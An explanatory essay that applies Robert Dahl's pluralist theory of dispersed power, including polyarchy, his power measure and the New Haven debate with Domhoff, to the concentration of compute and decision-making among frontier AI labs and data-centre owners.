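# Robert Dahl's theory of dispersed power and the control of frontier AI

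## Polyarchy, pluralism and who takes part in frontier AI

Robert A. Dahl (1915–2014) was an American political scientist at Yale University and the best-known member of the pluralist school, which led the study of American politics in the 1950s and 1960s. Pluralists held that in a large and varied society no single group has enough money, votes, knowledge or other means of influence to rule alone. They argued that groups therefore have to bargain, and that this keeps democracy stable.

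Frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time, is a hard case for this view. A few companies train the models, a few own the data centres used for training, and a great many people use the models or live with their effects. Few writers have applied Dahl's theory to these companies, so much of the application has to be inferred from his definitions, some of which differ from ordinary usage.

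### Democracy as an ideal, polyarchy as a fact

Dahl kept the word "democracy" for an ideal. In *Polyarchy* (1971), he wrote that its key characteristic is "the continuing responsiveness of the government to the preferences of its citizens", with all citizens counting as political equals. He compared a fully responsive system to a perfect vacuum, which can mark the end of a scale even if nobody has ever produced one. He thought no large country had reached that end, so he called the real regimes that come closest to it polyarchies, from the Greek for "many" and "rule". He wanted a separate name because people who use one word for both the ideal and existing institutions end up arguing about the word.

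For a government to stay responsive, Dahl argued, citizens need three opportunities. They must be able to form preferences, to make them known to one another and to the government (alone or in groups), and to have the government weigh them equally, whatever their content and whoever holds them. In a population of millions this takes eight guarantees:

- freedom to form and join organisations
- freedom of expression
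- the right to vote
- eligibility for public office
- the right of political leaders to compete for support and votes
- alternative sources of information
- free and fair elections
- institutions that make government policy depend on votes and other expressions of preference

Forming a preference requires five of the guarantees, since people who hear only one side and cannot organise will struggle to work out what they want. Making preferences known also requires eligibility for office and fair elections, and having them weighed equally requires all eight. Dahl later shortened the list to seven institutions in 1984 and six in *On Democracy* (2015 edition), without changing much of its substance.

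He then noticed that the eight guarantees measure two things, contestation and inclusiveness. Contestation is how far people can openly oppose those in power and replace them. Inclusiveness is the share of the population that may take part in that contest on a more or less equal footing. A country can score high or low on each independently, which gives four extreme types.

| | Few people may take part | Most people may take part |
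|---|---|---|
| **Open opposition** | Competitive oligarchy (Britain before 1867) | Polyarchy |
| **Little or no open opposition** | Closed hegemony | Inclusive hegemony (the Soviet Union) |

Dahl thought that most actual regimes probably fell somewhere in the middle, and he left the middle without a name.

In Britain the two dimensions, political competition and participation, developed generations apart. An organised opposition was still illegal at the end of the seventeenth century, but a hundred years later a "loyal" opposition sat in Parliament and governments faced real rivals. Only a tiny fraction of the population could take part, however, until Parliament widened the suffrage in 1867 and again in 1884.

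The Soviet Union was the opposite case, with universal suffrage but almost no means for citizens to oppose the government. Dahl thought that the right to participate loses most of its significance without the right to oppose. One can infer from this, though Dahl did not, that a chatbot with an enormous number of users is not inclusive in his sense, because using a product is not the same as having a share in decisions about it.

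### Control of leaders and control among leaders

The word polyarchy had an earlier, narrower meaning. In *Politics, Economics, and Welfare* (1953), Dahl and Charles Lindblom named four processes by which people in a society control one another. Dahl (1984), in *Polyarchy, Pluralism, and Scale*, recalled their formula for each. The price system is control of and by leaders, with buyers and sellers steering each other. Hierarchy is control by leaders, as in an army or a firm. Polyarchy is control of leaders by people who are not leaders. Bargaining is control among leaders.

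Polyarchy and bargaining are easy to confuse because both restrain the powerful. Suppose the heads of four AI companies agree to delay a risky model because each fears what the others would do if one went ahead. They have controlled one another, but nobody outside the group has controlled any of them or can hold them to the agreement if all four later find the delay inconvenient.

Dahl took a milder, real example from the Norwegian political scientist Stein Rokkan, who described Norway's cabinet as only one of four sides at a bargaining table, alongside labour, business and farmers. The electorate at large had chosen only the cabinet. Dahl saw great advantages in this way of governing, but also a danger that power over public matters would pass to organisations that voters could not control.

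All four processes are at work around AI companies. A customer who cancels a subscription uses the price system, and a chief executive who orders a release uses hierarchy. A company negotiating for space in a data centre is bargaining. Polyarchy applies where voters can remove the officials who make the rules for all of them. Applying the 1953 scheme this way is again an inference, but it shows that markets, chains of command and negotiations can all operate at once without giving an ordinary citizen any control over what the companies build. Talk of "checks" on AI companies tends to blur this point.

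### The pluralist chain

Dahl and Lindblom used "pluralism" to mean the existence of many different organisations that are largely independent of one another, and they held that polyarchy requires it. But in 1984 Dahl wrote that organisational pluralism "may not be a sufficient condition for polyarchy". So even a large number of independent AI companies would not by itself show that the public controls them.

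The classical theory starts from that fact and runs as a chain:

varied society → varied resources → no single dominant group → bargaining → stability

Most of the links appear in a later chapter of *Polyarchy*, where Dahl tries to explain why rich countries so often have competitive politics. An advanced economy needs engineers, accountants, lawyers, managers and workers who can read a blueprint, as well as thousands of specialised organisations such as banks, hospitals, universities and factories. Meeting those needs spreads political resources, meaning anything a person can use to influence others, such as knowledge, income, status, skill in organising or access to experts. In a conflict, people who hold these resources can resist a settlement by force and insist on negotiating. The country's leaders also have reason to bargain, because scientists and technicians work badly under threat.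 Over time, people come to expect disputes to be settled by bargaining.

The middle link, that no group dominates, rests on a claim about how the resources are spread. John Manley (1983), a critic who preferred to explain American politics by class, summarised the claim fairly in *Neo-Pluralism*. Early pluralists held that America had many competing elites, and that those active on one issue overlapped little with those active on another. They thought inequality was real but "noncumulative", meaning that most people had some resource and no single asset, including money, gave anyone excessive power. David Truman, another pluralist, added that people belong to several groups at once, so no one group commands their whole loyalty.

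For the last link, Manley drew on Dahl's 1967 textbook on American government. Dahl argued there that multiple centres of power tame power, keep coercion low, win the consent of all citizens in the long run, and settle conflicts peacefully to the benefit of most of the parties.

Each arrow in the chain is a separate empirical claim, and any of them can be false while the others are true. Dahl himself pointed to the Soviet Union and East Germany, which had fairly advanced economies but centrally dominated societies. A society might also distribute many kinds of resources widely and still leave the decisive one under the control of a few people. The step from bargaining to stability has a different weakness, which is that a bargain can last because the people who bear its costs had no part in negotiating it.

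Dahl became less confident over the years. By 1976 he and Lindblom were calling for major structural reforms and a redistribution of wealth and income. Manley thought the change was large enough to speak of two pluralisms, and the chain belongs to the earlier one.

### How far Dahl meant the theory to reach

Dahl's 1971 argument covers only national regimes. He allowed that some of it could doubtless apply to cities, trade unions, firms or churches, and he acknowledged critics who said that a country may have a competitive national government while many private organisations inside it are hegemonic or oligarchic. He thought that in many modern countries business firms offered fewer openings for opposition and participation than trade unions did, and trade unions fewer than city governments. He left all of these out because they would have required more data than the study could handle, a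 reason he called "pragmatic rather than theoretical". His theory could therefore in principle be applied to an AI company, but his evidence about countries does not show that it would work there.

He also denied that *Who Governs?*, his 1961 study of power in New Haven, set out a general pluralist theory. He pointed out in 1984 that the word "pluralism" is not in the book's index. He accepted some blame for the confusion because he had used the term without defining it rigorously, but he thought much of what was called "pluralist theory" was the work of hostile critics who had combined the opinions of writers who disagreed with one another.

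Size is a further limit. Dahl argued in *On Democracy* that governing a country democratically requires the institutions of polyarchy, but that a committee or a very small town can be highly democratic without parties and with hardly any elected officials, because its members can meet and decide things directly. The staff of an AI company might manage that, but the people its models affect could not. This suggests that the kind of institutions needed to control a company should depend on how many people its decisions affect, rather than how many it employs.

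### The actors in frontier AI

Applying Dahl's ideas to frontier AI requires a list of who is involved. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, says that researchers have paid little attention to measuring who takes part in AI's shifting power relations and who is only affected by them. A rough list can follow the supply chain, from hardware suppliers to people who never use a model. The description of what each actor can withhold from the next is a sketch based on how the industry ordinarily works, not a result from the index or from Dahl.

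A chipmaker such as Nvidia designs the processors used to train and run models. It can promise a cloud provider a large, early delivery or make it wait behind other customers. The cloud provider owns data centres and rents out their computing power, or compute. Its most demanding customers are the companies that train frontier models, called developers or labs. The provider can offer a developer a large block of reserved compute, sometimes with an investment, or it can raise the price, decline, or let a contract lapse.

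The developer controls the model itself. It decides which deployers (organisations that build someone else's model into their own products or work) get access, at what price and under what rules. It also chooses when to retire an old version on which a deployer may depend. The developer can give most of this power away by releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but it cannot take the files back once others have them.

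The deployer stands between the model and the user. A bank that uses a model for its help desk chooses what the model may discuss and whether a customer can reach a human. Users can withhold their money, attention and data, and can often switch to a rival product. But users also make decisions about other people. A manager who sifts job applications with a model, or a landlord who screens tenants with one, lets it affect people who never agreed to its use.

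Those applicants and tenants are affected non-users, as are illustrators whose pictures were used as training data and households next to a new data centre. They have no subscription to cancel or contract to renegotiate. Any resources they have lie outside the supply chain, in votes, courts, unions and the press.

Refusal can give customers power over suppliers as well as suppliers power over customers, since a cloud provider may depend heavily on one large developer's business. A single company can also fill several roles in the supply chain. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out compute, trains frontier models and builds them into its own products. The six kinds of actor are therefore not six independent centres of power, and Dahl's definition of pluralism depends on independence. National governments are outside the chain and can make law for any part of it.

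### Rivalry and inclusion

Several writers describe a concentration of power among AI developers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) refers to an oligopoly of five companies. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), the computer scientist Andy Konwinski argues against restricting access in the name of safety and warns of a drift towards a world in which a handful of companies decide who can work at the frontier and what research is permissible. The political scientist Allison Stanger goes further in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026), likening the rules that a few private firms are writing to a new constitution.

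An oligopoly is a market with few sellers, whereas Dahl's "competitive oligarchy" is a regime in which rivals compete openly but only a few people may take part. If several labs compete hard while everyone else has no share in their decisions, they resemble the parliamentary factions in Britain's competitive oligarchy before 1867.

That comparison is an inference from Dahl's definitions, and either half of it could be wrong. The labs may be less politically competitive than the label implies. Contestation means being able to oppose and replace those in power, and a rival that wins over a lab's customers does not remove the lab's directors or reverse their decisions. The public may also be less shut out than voteless Britons were, since many of the people affected live in polyarchies and can influence the labs through their governments.

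"Pluralism" is now used for both halves, which adds to the confusion. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which proposes an "AI Pluralism Index", defines AI pluralism as the ability of affected stakeholders to shape the objectives, constraints and outcomes of AI development. This is much closer to what Dahl called inclusiveness.

The dispersal of power among leaders and the inclusion of everyone else should be judged separately, because a change that improves one can leave the other unchanged or make it worse. Ten more labs would add rivals but give non-users no say. A single public laboratory answerable to an elected parliament might give voters some control over frontier AI while removing most of the rivalry.

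## How scattered resources are supposed to prevent domination

To test the claim that no single group dominates, one must first decide what counts as power. Dahl settled on a definition in 1957, and it informed his study of New Haven a few years later. In *Polyarchy* he then asked who can punish whom within a whole country.

### A measure of power

Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), started from an everyday idea: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Someone who stands on an American street corner ordering drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, since they would keep to the right anyway. A police officer who sends the traffic down a side street does. To turn this into a number, Dahl compared two probabilities:

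M = P(B does x, if A acts) − P(B does x, if A does not act)

Dahl gave the example of a student named Jones, who has about one chance in a hundred of reading the economic history *The Great Transformation* over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him unless he reads it, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred. The amount of Dahl's power over Jones's holiday reading, M, is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If a polite request leaves the chance at one in a hundred, M is zero. M is negative when a request makes the action less likely, as when a father asks his son to mow the lawn and the son reliably goes swimming instead.

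Dahl distinguished the amount of A's power over B from its base, which is whatever A can draw on (such as a teacher's right to fail a student), and from its scope, which is what A can get B to do. Because a base has no effect until someone uses it, a list of who owns money, patents or data centres shows only who might have power.

Differences in scope make power hard to compare. Dahl could get ten students to turn up for an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the drivers who parked near his office from overstaying. He thought it would be arbitrary to say which had more power, because the people and the actions were too different. Dahl was not writing about AI, but by the same reasoning, no single score could capture a cloud provider's power if it were great over when a developer trains its next model and almost nonexistent over what the model refuses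 to do.

Dahl and two colleagues applied a version of the measure to the US Senate. They ranked 34 senators by how closely the Senate's decisions from 1946 to 1954 followed their positions, once for foreign policy and once for taxes and the economy. Of the twelve most influential senators on taxes and the economy, only three were also in the top group on foreign policy, and six were in the bottom group. Influence on one subject was a poor guide to influence on the other, as a pluralist would expect.

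The ranking had a flaw, which Dahl called the problem of the chameleon. The researchers had no record of what each senator did before a vote, so they relied on the vote itself. A senator who merely guessed which side would win and joined it would look very powerful.

### Who governed New Haven

*Who Governs?* is about New Haven, a city of roughly 160,000 people with very unequal resources. In 1957 its fifty largest property owners, fewer than one taxpayer in 1,600, held nearly a third of the assessed value of its real estate. In 1949 one family in forty had an income of $10,000 or more, while over one in five had less than $1,000. But nearly every adult could vote. Dahl wanted to know whether the inequalities were cumulative, so that people who had a lot of one resource also had a lot of the others, or dispersed, so that they often had little of another.

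Inequalities in political resources had once been cumulative. Until about 1840 a small Congregationalist and Federalist elite, the "patricians", had the money, the education, the social standing and the public offices. Industrialists then took over the wealth and the leading posts in business and government, while the patricians kept their standing and schooling. The "ex-plebes", politicians from immigrant and working-class families, came next. They had little money or standing but were popular with voters. That popularity won them office, which gave them legal authority and city jobs to hand out. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Stone (2009) describes this change as modernisation, in which democratic elections and a growing division of roles replaced rule by notables. Dahl thought that industrial society had dispersed political inequality without getting rid of it.

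For the 1950s, Dahl examined decisions about urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations. According to *Democracy's Power Structure*, a magazine review of his book, his research centered on trying to identify, from interviews and public records, everyone who took part in these decisions between 1955 and 1959. The most influential were those who had got a proposal adopted or blocked one. Only a few people in each area had this direct influence, and they were mostly different people from one area to the next. Ordinary citizens had moderate indirect influence, because elected leaders kept considering what voters would accept.

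Dahl also looked for a hidden upper class. He listed 231 "social notables", whose families had attended the city's debutante ball in any of three years, and 238 "economic notables", such as bank directors and the heads of firms with large properties. Only 24 people were on both lists. Party leaders picked the candidates for mayor without help from either group. He found no economic notables and only a handful of social notables involved in the school decisions.

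Redevelopment was a partial exception. *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, a long attack on the study by the sociologist G. William Domhoff, reports Dahl's finding that notables were involved 27 times as often as chance would predict, yet made up only 10 per cent of the participants. Both figures can be right because there were only about 445 notables, less than a third of one per cent of the city. Dahl gave their presence little weight because many of them sat on an advisory committee that he regarded as the mayor's rubber stamp.

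Even if no secret group ran the city, someone still had to coordinate its policies. Dahl considered five ways leaders might do this.

| Pattern | How leaders settle policy | Where Dahl found it |
|---|---|---|
| Covert rule by economic notables | Rich private citizens agree among themselves in clubs, homes and offices | Not in New Haven in the 1950s |
| Executive-centred coalition | An elected leader holds together groups that depend on that leader | Under Mayor Richard Lee |
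| Coalition of chieftains | Leaders who need one another trade information and favours | Briefly, before Lee's coalition |
| Separate spheres of influence | Each set of leaders runs its own area and leaves the others alone | Before 1953 |
| Open rivalry | Leaders fight it out through votes, courts or elections | Between the political parties |

In the fourth pattern, different people lead in each area and nobody dominates the whole. It passes the pluralists' usual test, but awkwardly for them, it can still leave the public with little influence. Dahl noticed that leaders who stay out of one another's areas have less reason to appeal to the public, so policy comes closer to what they and their special followings want. Scattered power protects ordinary citizens best when the leaders disagree and have to look for support. Citizens then hear more than one account of the facts, and one group's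 pressure can offset another's.

Dahl also relied on what he called slack, the political resources that people have but do not use. Most citizens spend little of their time, money or skill on politics. A rich man may spend his money on paintings instead of political influence, so it is a mistake to count all his wealth as power he already exercises. People can draw on slack when a decision threatens them. In one of the book's cases, working-class residents of the Hill, a New Haven neighbourhood, organised against a plan to put up metal houses nearby and won, although most of them had taken little part in politics before.

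A leader can also use slack. Lee became powerful by putting together support that others had left unused. Fighting back also takes time and effort, which people may not think worthwhile for a small or uncertain harm.

### Domhoff's reply

Domhoff examined club lists, company boards and transcripts of Dahl's interviews, which Dahl let him see. He defined the local upper class as the families who belonged to at least one of three social clubs, about 1,350 in all. Of Dahl's 238 economic notables, 43 per cent belonged to these clubs, compared with the 10 per cent Dahl had found through the debutante ball.

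Some of that jump comes from the definition, because a list of 1,350 families will overlap more with almost any group than a list of 231 will. But those families were less than one per cent of the county's population, so a 43 per cent overlap is still large. The overlap was greatest at the centre of the business community. The First New Haven National Bank held half of the city's commercial bank assets, and 24 of its 25 directors were in at least one club. Domhoff also found that 32 of the area's 33 largest industrial firms had at least one link to the network of banks, utilities and law firms around First New Haven.

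Other parts of Domhoff's evidence can be read as support for Dahl. The clubs shut out Jews and most Italian Americans, and Domhoff used this to explain why so few small bankers and property owners appeared among Dahl's social notables. But people with money and no social standing are an example of what Dahl meant by dispersed inequalities.

Domhoff had a stronger objection to the choice of issues. He argued that nominations decide who holds an office, but nobody had shown that the choice of candidate changed any policy that business cared about. Most notables lived in the suburbs, so party rules barred them from leadership in the city, and many sent their children to private schools. They did care about the cost of public schools, and had a good deal of control over it through the city's Board of Finance. The mayor appointed the board's members, most of whom came from business. The elected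 aldermen could raise the tax rate it recommended but not lower it, and could cut its departmental budgets but not increase them. A study of who promotes a new eye-testing programme in schools would miss this control over spending.

The main dispute was over redevelopment, in which the city used federal money to buy land it classed as slums, clear it, and sell it to developers, businesses and universities. Dahl held that the leadership came mostly from Mayor Lee, who had to bargain, threaten and cajole to win the notables' support. Domhoff found that business and Yale University had backed the programme earlier and more strongly than anyone else. He argued that it took off in 1954 and 1955, after federal law changed, the state's highest court issued a ruling, and the state decided to pay for a highway. By 1972 New Haven had received $1,018 per resident, more than twice as much as Newark or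 Boston, the next highest. Domhoff attributed this largely to Yale, one of whose trustees, Senator Prescott Bush, sat on the Senate committee for urban renewal.

Yet Domhoff conceded that Lee and his aides were very important in carrying out the programme, that business leaders could not bring the smaller owners into line, and that by 1957 the mayor's people controlled the programme almost completely.

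Dahl's own measure of power shows why it is so hard to choose between the two accounts. Measuring business's power over redevelopment requires knowing how likely the programme was without pressure from business, and measuring Lee's requires knowing how likely it was without him. Both wanted roughly the same thing, so either could have been the chameleon, going along with what the other brought about. Domhoff proved that business got much of what it wanted, but only a case in which the mayor and the bank wanted opposite things would show which of them could make the other give way.

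Pluralists defended studying decisions partly by criticizing the alternative. The sociologist Floyd Hunter had asked leaders in Atlanta to choose, from a list of forty people, the ten they would want to decide on a major project. He concluded from their answers that a small group ran the city. Dahl objected that the question lumped all projects together. The leaders might have named different people for taxes, schools and attracting new industry, in which case Hunter found a single small group only because he hadn't asked about each kind of project separately.

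A theory of secret rule is also hard to refute because its supporters can treat missing evidence as a sign that the rulers hide well. Dahl replied that researchers had had little trouble finding such groups in other cities, but none of the fifty prominent people interviewed in New Haven had hinted at one. The transcripts weaken this reply a little, because an official of the city's redevelopment agency told one of Dahl's assistants that nothing got done in town without the First New Haven National Bank. The remark deserved more attention than it got, even though a bank whose support everyone openly seeks is not a secret cabal.

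Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, adds that the dispute was mostly about method. The best-known critics objected that decisions do not show which issues someone has kept off the agenda, but they attacked only one of the book's six measures of influence, and Baldwin thinks the 1957 definition was broad enough to cover their cases. Dahl still revised it in 1976 to refer to what A prefers instead of what A does. This made room for anticipated reactions, as when a mayor drops a plan expecting the bank to dislike it, though nobody there has said anything. The new definition covers this case, but a researcher who traces proposals might never hear of the plan.

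### Who is able to punish whom

State and national governments kept New Haven's politicians from jailing one another, but no higher government restrains a national one. In *Polyarchy*, Dahl therefore looked at the means a government can use against its opponents. These are violence, through the police and the army, and what he called socioeconomic sanctions, meaning control over jobs and money, the means of communication, and education. He argued that a government is more likely to tolerate opposition when it is less able to use either.

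The means of coercion may be so scattered that no unified group controls them, or they may be neutralized because the army is tiny or stays out of politics. Eighteenth-century Britain had hardly any professional army or police, and its powerful navy was little use for coercing people at home. The United States became a polyarchy without a standing army or a national police force, and gun ownership was widespread. Dahl set out the possibilities in a grid.

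| | Government can use the sanctions | Government cannot use them |
|---|---|---|
| **Opposition can use them** | Dispersed: good for competitive politics | Monopoly of the opposition: weak, unstable government |
| **Opposition cannot use them** | Monopoly of the government: worst for competitive politics | Neutralised: good for competitive politics |

People who worry only about state power tend to overlook the top right cell, where a group outside the government holds the sanctions and the government has none. Dahl thought a pure case could hardly exist, since a government with no sanctions would not be a government. But he saw something close to it where a small group of local or foreign owners monopolised a country's economic resources, or where the army removed governments it disliked, as in Argentina. Taking sanctions away from the state does not prevent domination if one private group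 ends up with them. This would apply to a technology company as much as to a landowner, though Dahl did not discuss technology companies.

A group can monopolize violence without monopolizing economic sanctions. Dahl described Spain, Portugal and Argentina around 1970 as countries with fairly scattered economic sanctions but a monopoly of violence. He thought the reverse was rare, because an elite that controlled the economy could usually get control of the army too.

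Where armies are large, as in most modern countries, preventing military rule depends entirely on whether soldiers believe they should obey civilians. Dahl's example of a country whose soldiers held this belief was Chile. The belief seems to have restrained the army for a long time, but in 1973, two years after Dahl's book came out, the army overthrew the elected government.

His chapter also explains how sanctions come to be scattered. In a farming society, land is the main source of income and status, so unequal landholding leads to cumulative inequality in nearly everything. Weapons can make this worse. An armoured knight could defeat peasants who could never afford his equipment, and the Spanish conquerors of Mexico and Peru had the only horses and muskets. In such societies, a small minority used its advantages to take over the government, then used the government to increase those advantages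 until famine, revolt or invasion set a limit.

Dahl's "free farmers", in countries such as Switzerland, Norway and the United States, had more equal holdings and believed in equality. Cheap muskets and rifles in America, and mountains in Switzerland and Norway, made it hard for anyone to monopolise force. These factors strengthened one another and together favoured competitive politics. The musket worked against equality in Peru but for it in the United States, which shows that a new technology's effect on power depends on its cost and on who can get it.

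Classical liberals had argued that in industrial societies, competitive politics requires a competitive economy, which requires private ownership. Dahl accepted only part of this. Private ownership was not enough to secure competitive politics, since Italy, Germany and Japan had all combined it with dictatorship. Nor did democracy depend on a pure market. Sweden was plainly a polyarchy, though its government, social security and public enterprises accounted for 53 per cent of national product in 1959. Dahl's concern was whether many separate bodies made the economic decisions, whoever owned those bodies.

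Dahl concluded that even a socialist economy might support an opposition if it was decentralised enough, and pointed to Yugoslavia as the most decentralised example. Yugoslavia broke up in the early 1990s without ever having held a competitive federal election, so this part of his argument was never properly tested. The other part of his argument bears more directly on AI. If Dahl was right, the fact that private companies build frontier models is weak evidence that power is dispersed. One would have to know how many of those companies can make important decisions without another's permission.

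### Divisions that cut across one another

Scattered resources stop one group from overpowering the rest, but several groups could still form a permanent alliance. Pluralists thought cross-cutting divisions would prevent this. Two divisions cut across each other when people on the same side of one are on opposite sides of the other, as when members of the same party disagree about trade.

James Madison made an early version of the argument in 1787, in the tenth of the *Federalist* papers. A large republic contains more interests than a small one, he wrote, so a majority is less likely to have a common reason to oppress everyone else, and will find it harder to act together if it does. Madison was worried about majorities here, because he expected ordinary voting to defeat a dangerous minority. His argument is therefore less reassuring about a small group whose strength does not come from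 votes.

In *The Governmental Process* (1951), David Truman argued that when people belong to overlapping groups, conflicts between those groups also arise within the individual. A union leader who offends churchgoing members, for example, risks losing them. In *Political Man* (1960), Seymour Martin Lipset extended the argument to whole countries. He thought democracy was more stable where ties to both sides of a conflict were common, because people with such ties have reason to take the conflict less bitterly.

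Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor proposed a way to measure the idea in *The Analysis of Political Cleavages* (1970). Their index is the share of all pairs of people in a group who are on the same side of one division and on opposite sides of the other. Suppose 100 legislators belong to two equal parties and are also evenly split over a bill to license AI developers. They form 4,950 pairs.

- If party has nothing to do with the bill, there are 25 legislators in each of the four combinations. Of the pairs, 2,500 agree on exactly one of the two divisions, and the index is about 0.5.
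- If 40 of the 50 members in each party follow the party line, 1,600 pairs do so, and the index is about 0.32.
- If every member follows the party line, no pair does so, and the index is 0.

In the last case, legislators who disagree about the bill always belong to different parties, so the losers cannot seek allies from the other party on this issue by offering help on the next.

With two-way divisions in a large group, the index cannot rise much above 0.5, but a score of 0.5 does not always reflect what Lipset hoped for. If all 100 legislators supported the bill, the index would still be about 0.5, because members of different parties would agree on it. The index also counts every person once, regardless of how much they care or whether one side has most of the money. A country could score well while a small, determined group won every time because its many opponents were divided.

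### What the mechanism needs

Dahl's evidence and his critics' objections suggest four conditions that must hold for scattered resources to prevent domination, though Dahl never drew up a single list himself.

Scattered resources can prevent domination only if people cannot freely convert one kind into another. New Haven's politics opened up because wealth did not bring popularity with voters, nor did popularity bring admission to the Lawn Club. If money could reliably buy office, expertise and favourable news coverage, these four resources would in effect be one. Conversion is a matter of degree, and the bank directors Domhoff studied, with their clubs and their colleagues on the Board of Finance, could convert their resources more easily than Dahl allowed. For an AI company, it matters how far computing power brings in revenue, skilled staff and access to officials, and how far these bring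 more computing power.

For scattered resources to prevent domination, alliances have to change from issue to issue. A group that loses today will accept the result more readily if some of the winners may need its help tomorrow. The Senate rankings and a high score on Rae and Taylor's index are signs of shifting alliances, but not proof. When the same coalition wins on every important subject, its members have no need to compromise, even if they are rivals in other respects. Separate spheres of influence also keep alliances from changing, though less visibly, because leaders who are never involved in the same issue have no occasion to change sides.

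Those affected must be able to organise. The residents of the Hill lived close together, knew what the developer planned and could vote against the aldermen. The poor families displaced by redevelopment also had votes, but these did not save their neighbourhoods. Slack is little use to people who learn of a decision too late or cannot find the others it has harmed. Job applicants turned down by an AI model would face the same difficulty, because they rarely know one another and may not know that an employer used a model. This is an inference from Dahl's theory, which deals more with people who choose not to use their resources than with people who cannot combine them.

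The last condition is that nobody monopolises sanctions. The other three assume that people can oppose the powerful without losing their safety or their living. Most of Dahl's cases concern governments, but his grid also covers private owners, who can be dangerous without an army. If one company could cut off a service that ministries, hospitals and newspapers all depended on, it would have an economic sanction against the officials who regulate it and the journalists who report on it.

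## How widely control over frontier AI is spread

Compute, money, customers and good models are political resources in Dahl's sense, since a company can use any of them to influence others. Compute is the easiest to count, because chip sales, electricity use and financial filings give clues about who has it. Researchers can use such counts to estimate how concentrated each layer of the supply chain is and whether the same companies lead in several layers.

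### The Herfindahl index and the effective number

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index. They take each holder's share of the total, square it, and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Four companies with a quarter each have an index of 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one has 70 per cent and the other three have 10 per cent each, the index is 0.52. A monopolist scores 1. Since few people have a feeling for what 0.52 means, it helps to turn the index upside down:

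N = 1 / H

N, the effective number, is how many equal-sized holders would produce the same index. It is 4 in the first example and about 1.9 in the second, so the four unequal companies in the second example are about as concentrated as two equal ones.

### Five developers

The research group Epoch AI has estimated how much compute five of the largest developers use for research, training and running their models. It measures compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the rated speed of one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. The amounts and ranges below are for December 2025 and come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The shares and squares are calculated from those amounts.

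| Lab | Compute used (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 | 1.251–2.185 | 28.4% | 0.081 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.583 | 1.008–2.549 | 25.8% | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 1.190 | 0.842–1.717 | 19.4% | 0.038 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.996 | 0.606–1.638 | 16.3% | 0.026 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.615 | 0.551–0.700 | 10.0% | 0.010 |

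The squares add up to about 0.222, which makes the effective number about 4.5. The maximum for five labs is 5, so these five had fairly equal compute. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if the squares add up to more than 0.18, but the guidelines concern market shares, and the table covers only the compute of five selected labs.

The ranges are wide because only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over several years, in units of electrical power, and the other estimates need guesswork. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the figure for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors how much power it thought Anthropic had. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI estimated how much compute the parent company owned and then guessed how much of it went to the frontier lab rather than to advertising and other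 products. If each lab can be anywhere in its range, the effective number is between about 3.6 and 4.9. Even at the low end, no lab has a majority of the five's compute.

A bigger weakness is that the index treats every holder as a separate decision-maker. Google owns part of Anthropic and supplies much of its compute, and counting the two as one lowers the effective number to about 3.1. Counting OpenAI and Google DeepMind as one would lower it to about 2.7, though there is no sign that they act together.

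The same calculation with Epoch AI's estimates for December 2024 gives about 4.6, so the distribution of compute among the five labs hardly changed in a year, even though their combined compute grew roughly fourfold.

In more recent figures, Anthropic and OpenAI appear to be pulling ahead of other labs. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. SpaceXAI's parent company has started renting some of its data centres to Anthropic and Google.

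Contracts for future compute are even more concentrated. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) attributes $730 billion to OpenAI and $672 billion to Anthropic, which gives an effective number of about 2.5 buyers. The tally comes from a stock-news service and counts the full value of each contract, including money the buyers may never spend. It also excludes compute that companies build for themselves, so it understates Google's compute.

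All these figures compare the labs with one another, not with other users of AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the five labs' combined share of the world total at probably less than half at the end of 2025, with OpenAI at 10 to 15 per cent. Compute outside the five labs goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, and systems that choose what people see on social media, among other uses. This is good evidence against the idea that a few labs already use most of the world's AI compute.

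It may not stay true for long. The same article gives a rough illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. Their share would reach two-fifths after two and a half years and about four-fifths after five. Its author doubts that such growth can last, because the industry would have to more than double its annual investment, already close to $1 trillion, to keep up.

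### Data centres and chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Most of it belongs to five American companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that together they owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The five frontier labs used about 38 per cent of the compute in operation, if that total was about 16 million H100-equivalents, which is Epoch AI's central guess. So ownership is much more concentrated than use.

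Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone owned about a quarter of the total and Meta roughly a tenth. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the leading American owners, though the estimate leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. Given these figures, the effective number of owners cannot be above about nine, however Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle divide their share.

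Epoch AI counts the technology company that controls a data centre as its owner, even when outside investors hold part of it or the company has pledged it as security for a loan. That is the right choice for studying control, but it leaves out lenders, who may gain a say if a borrower gets into financial trouble.

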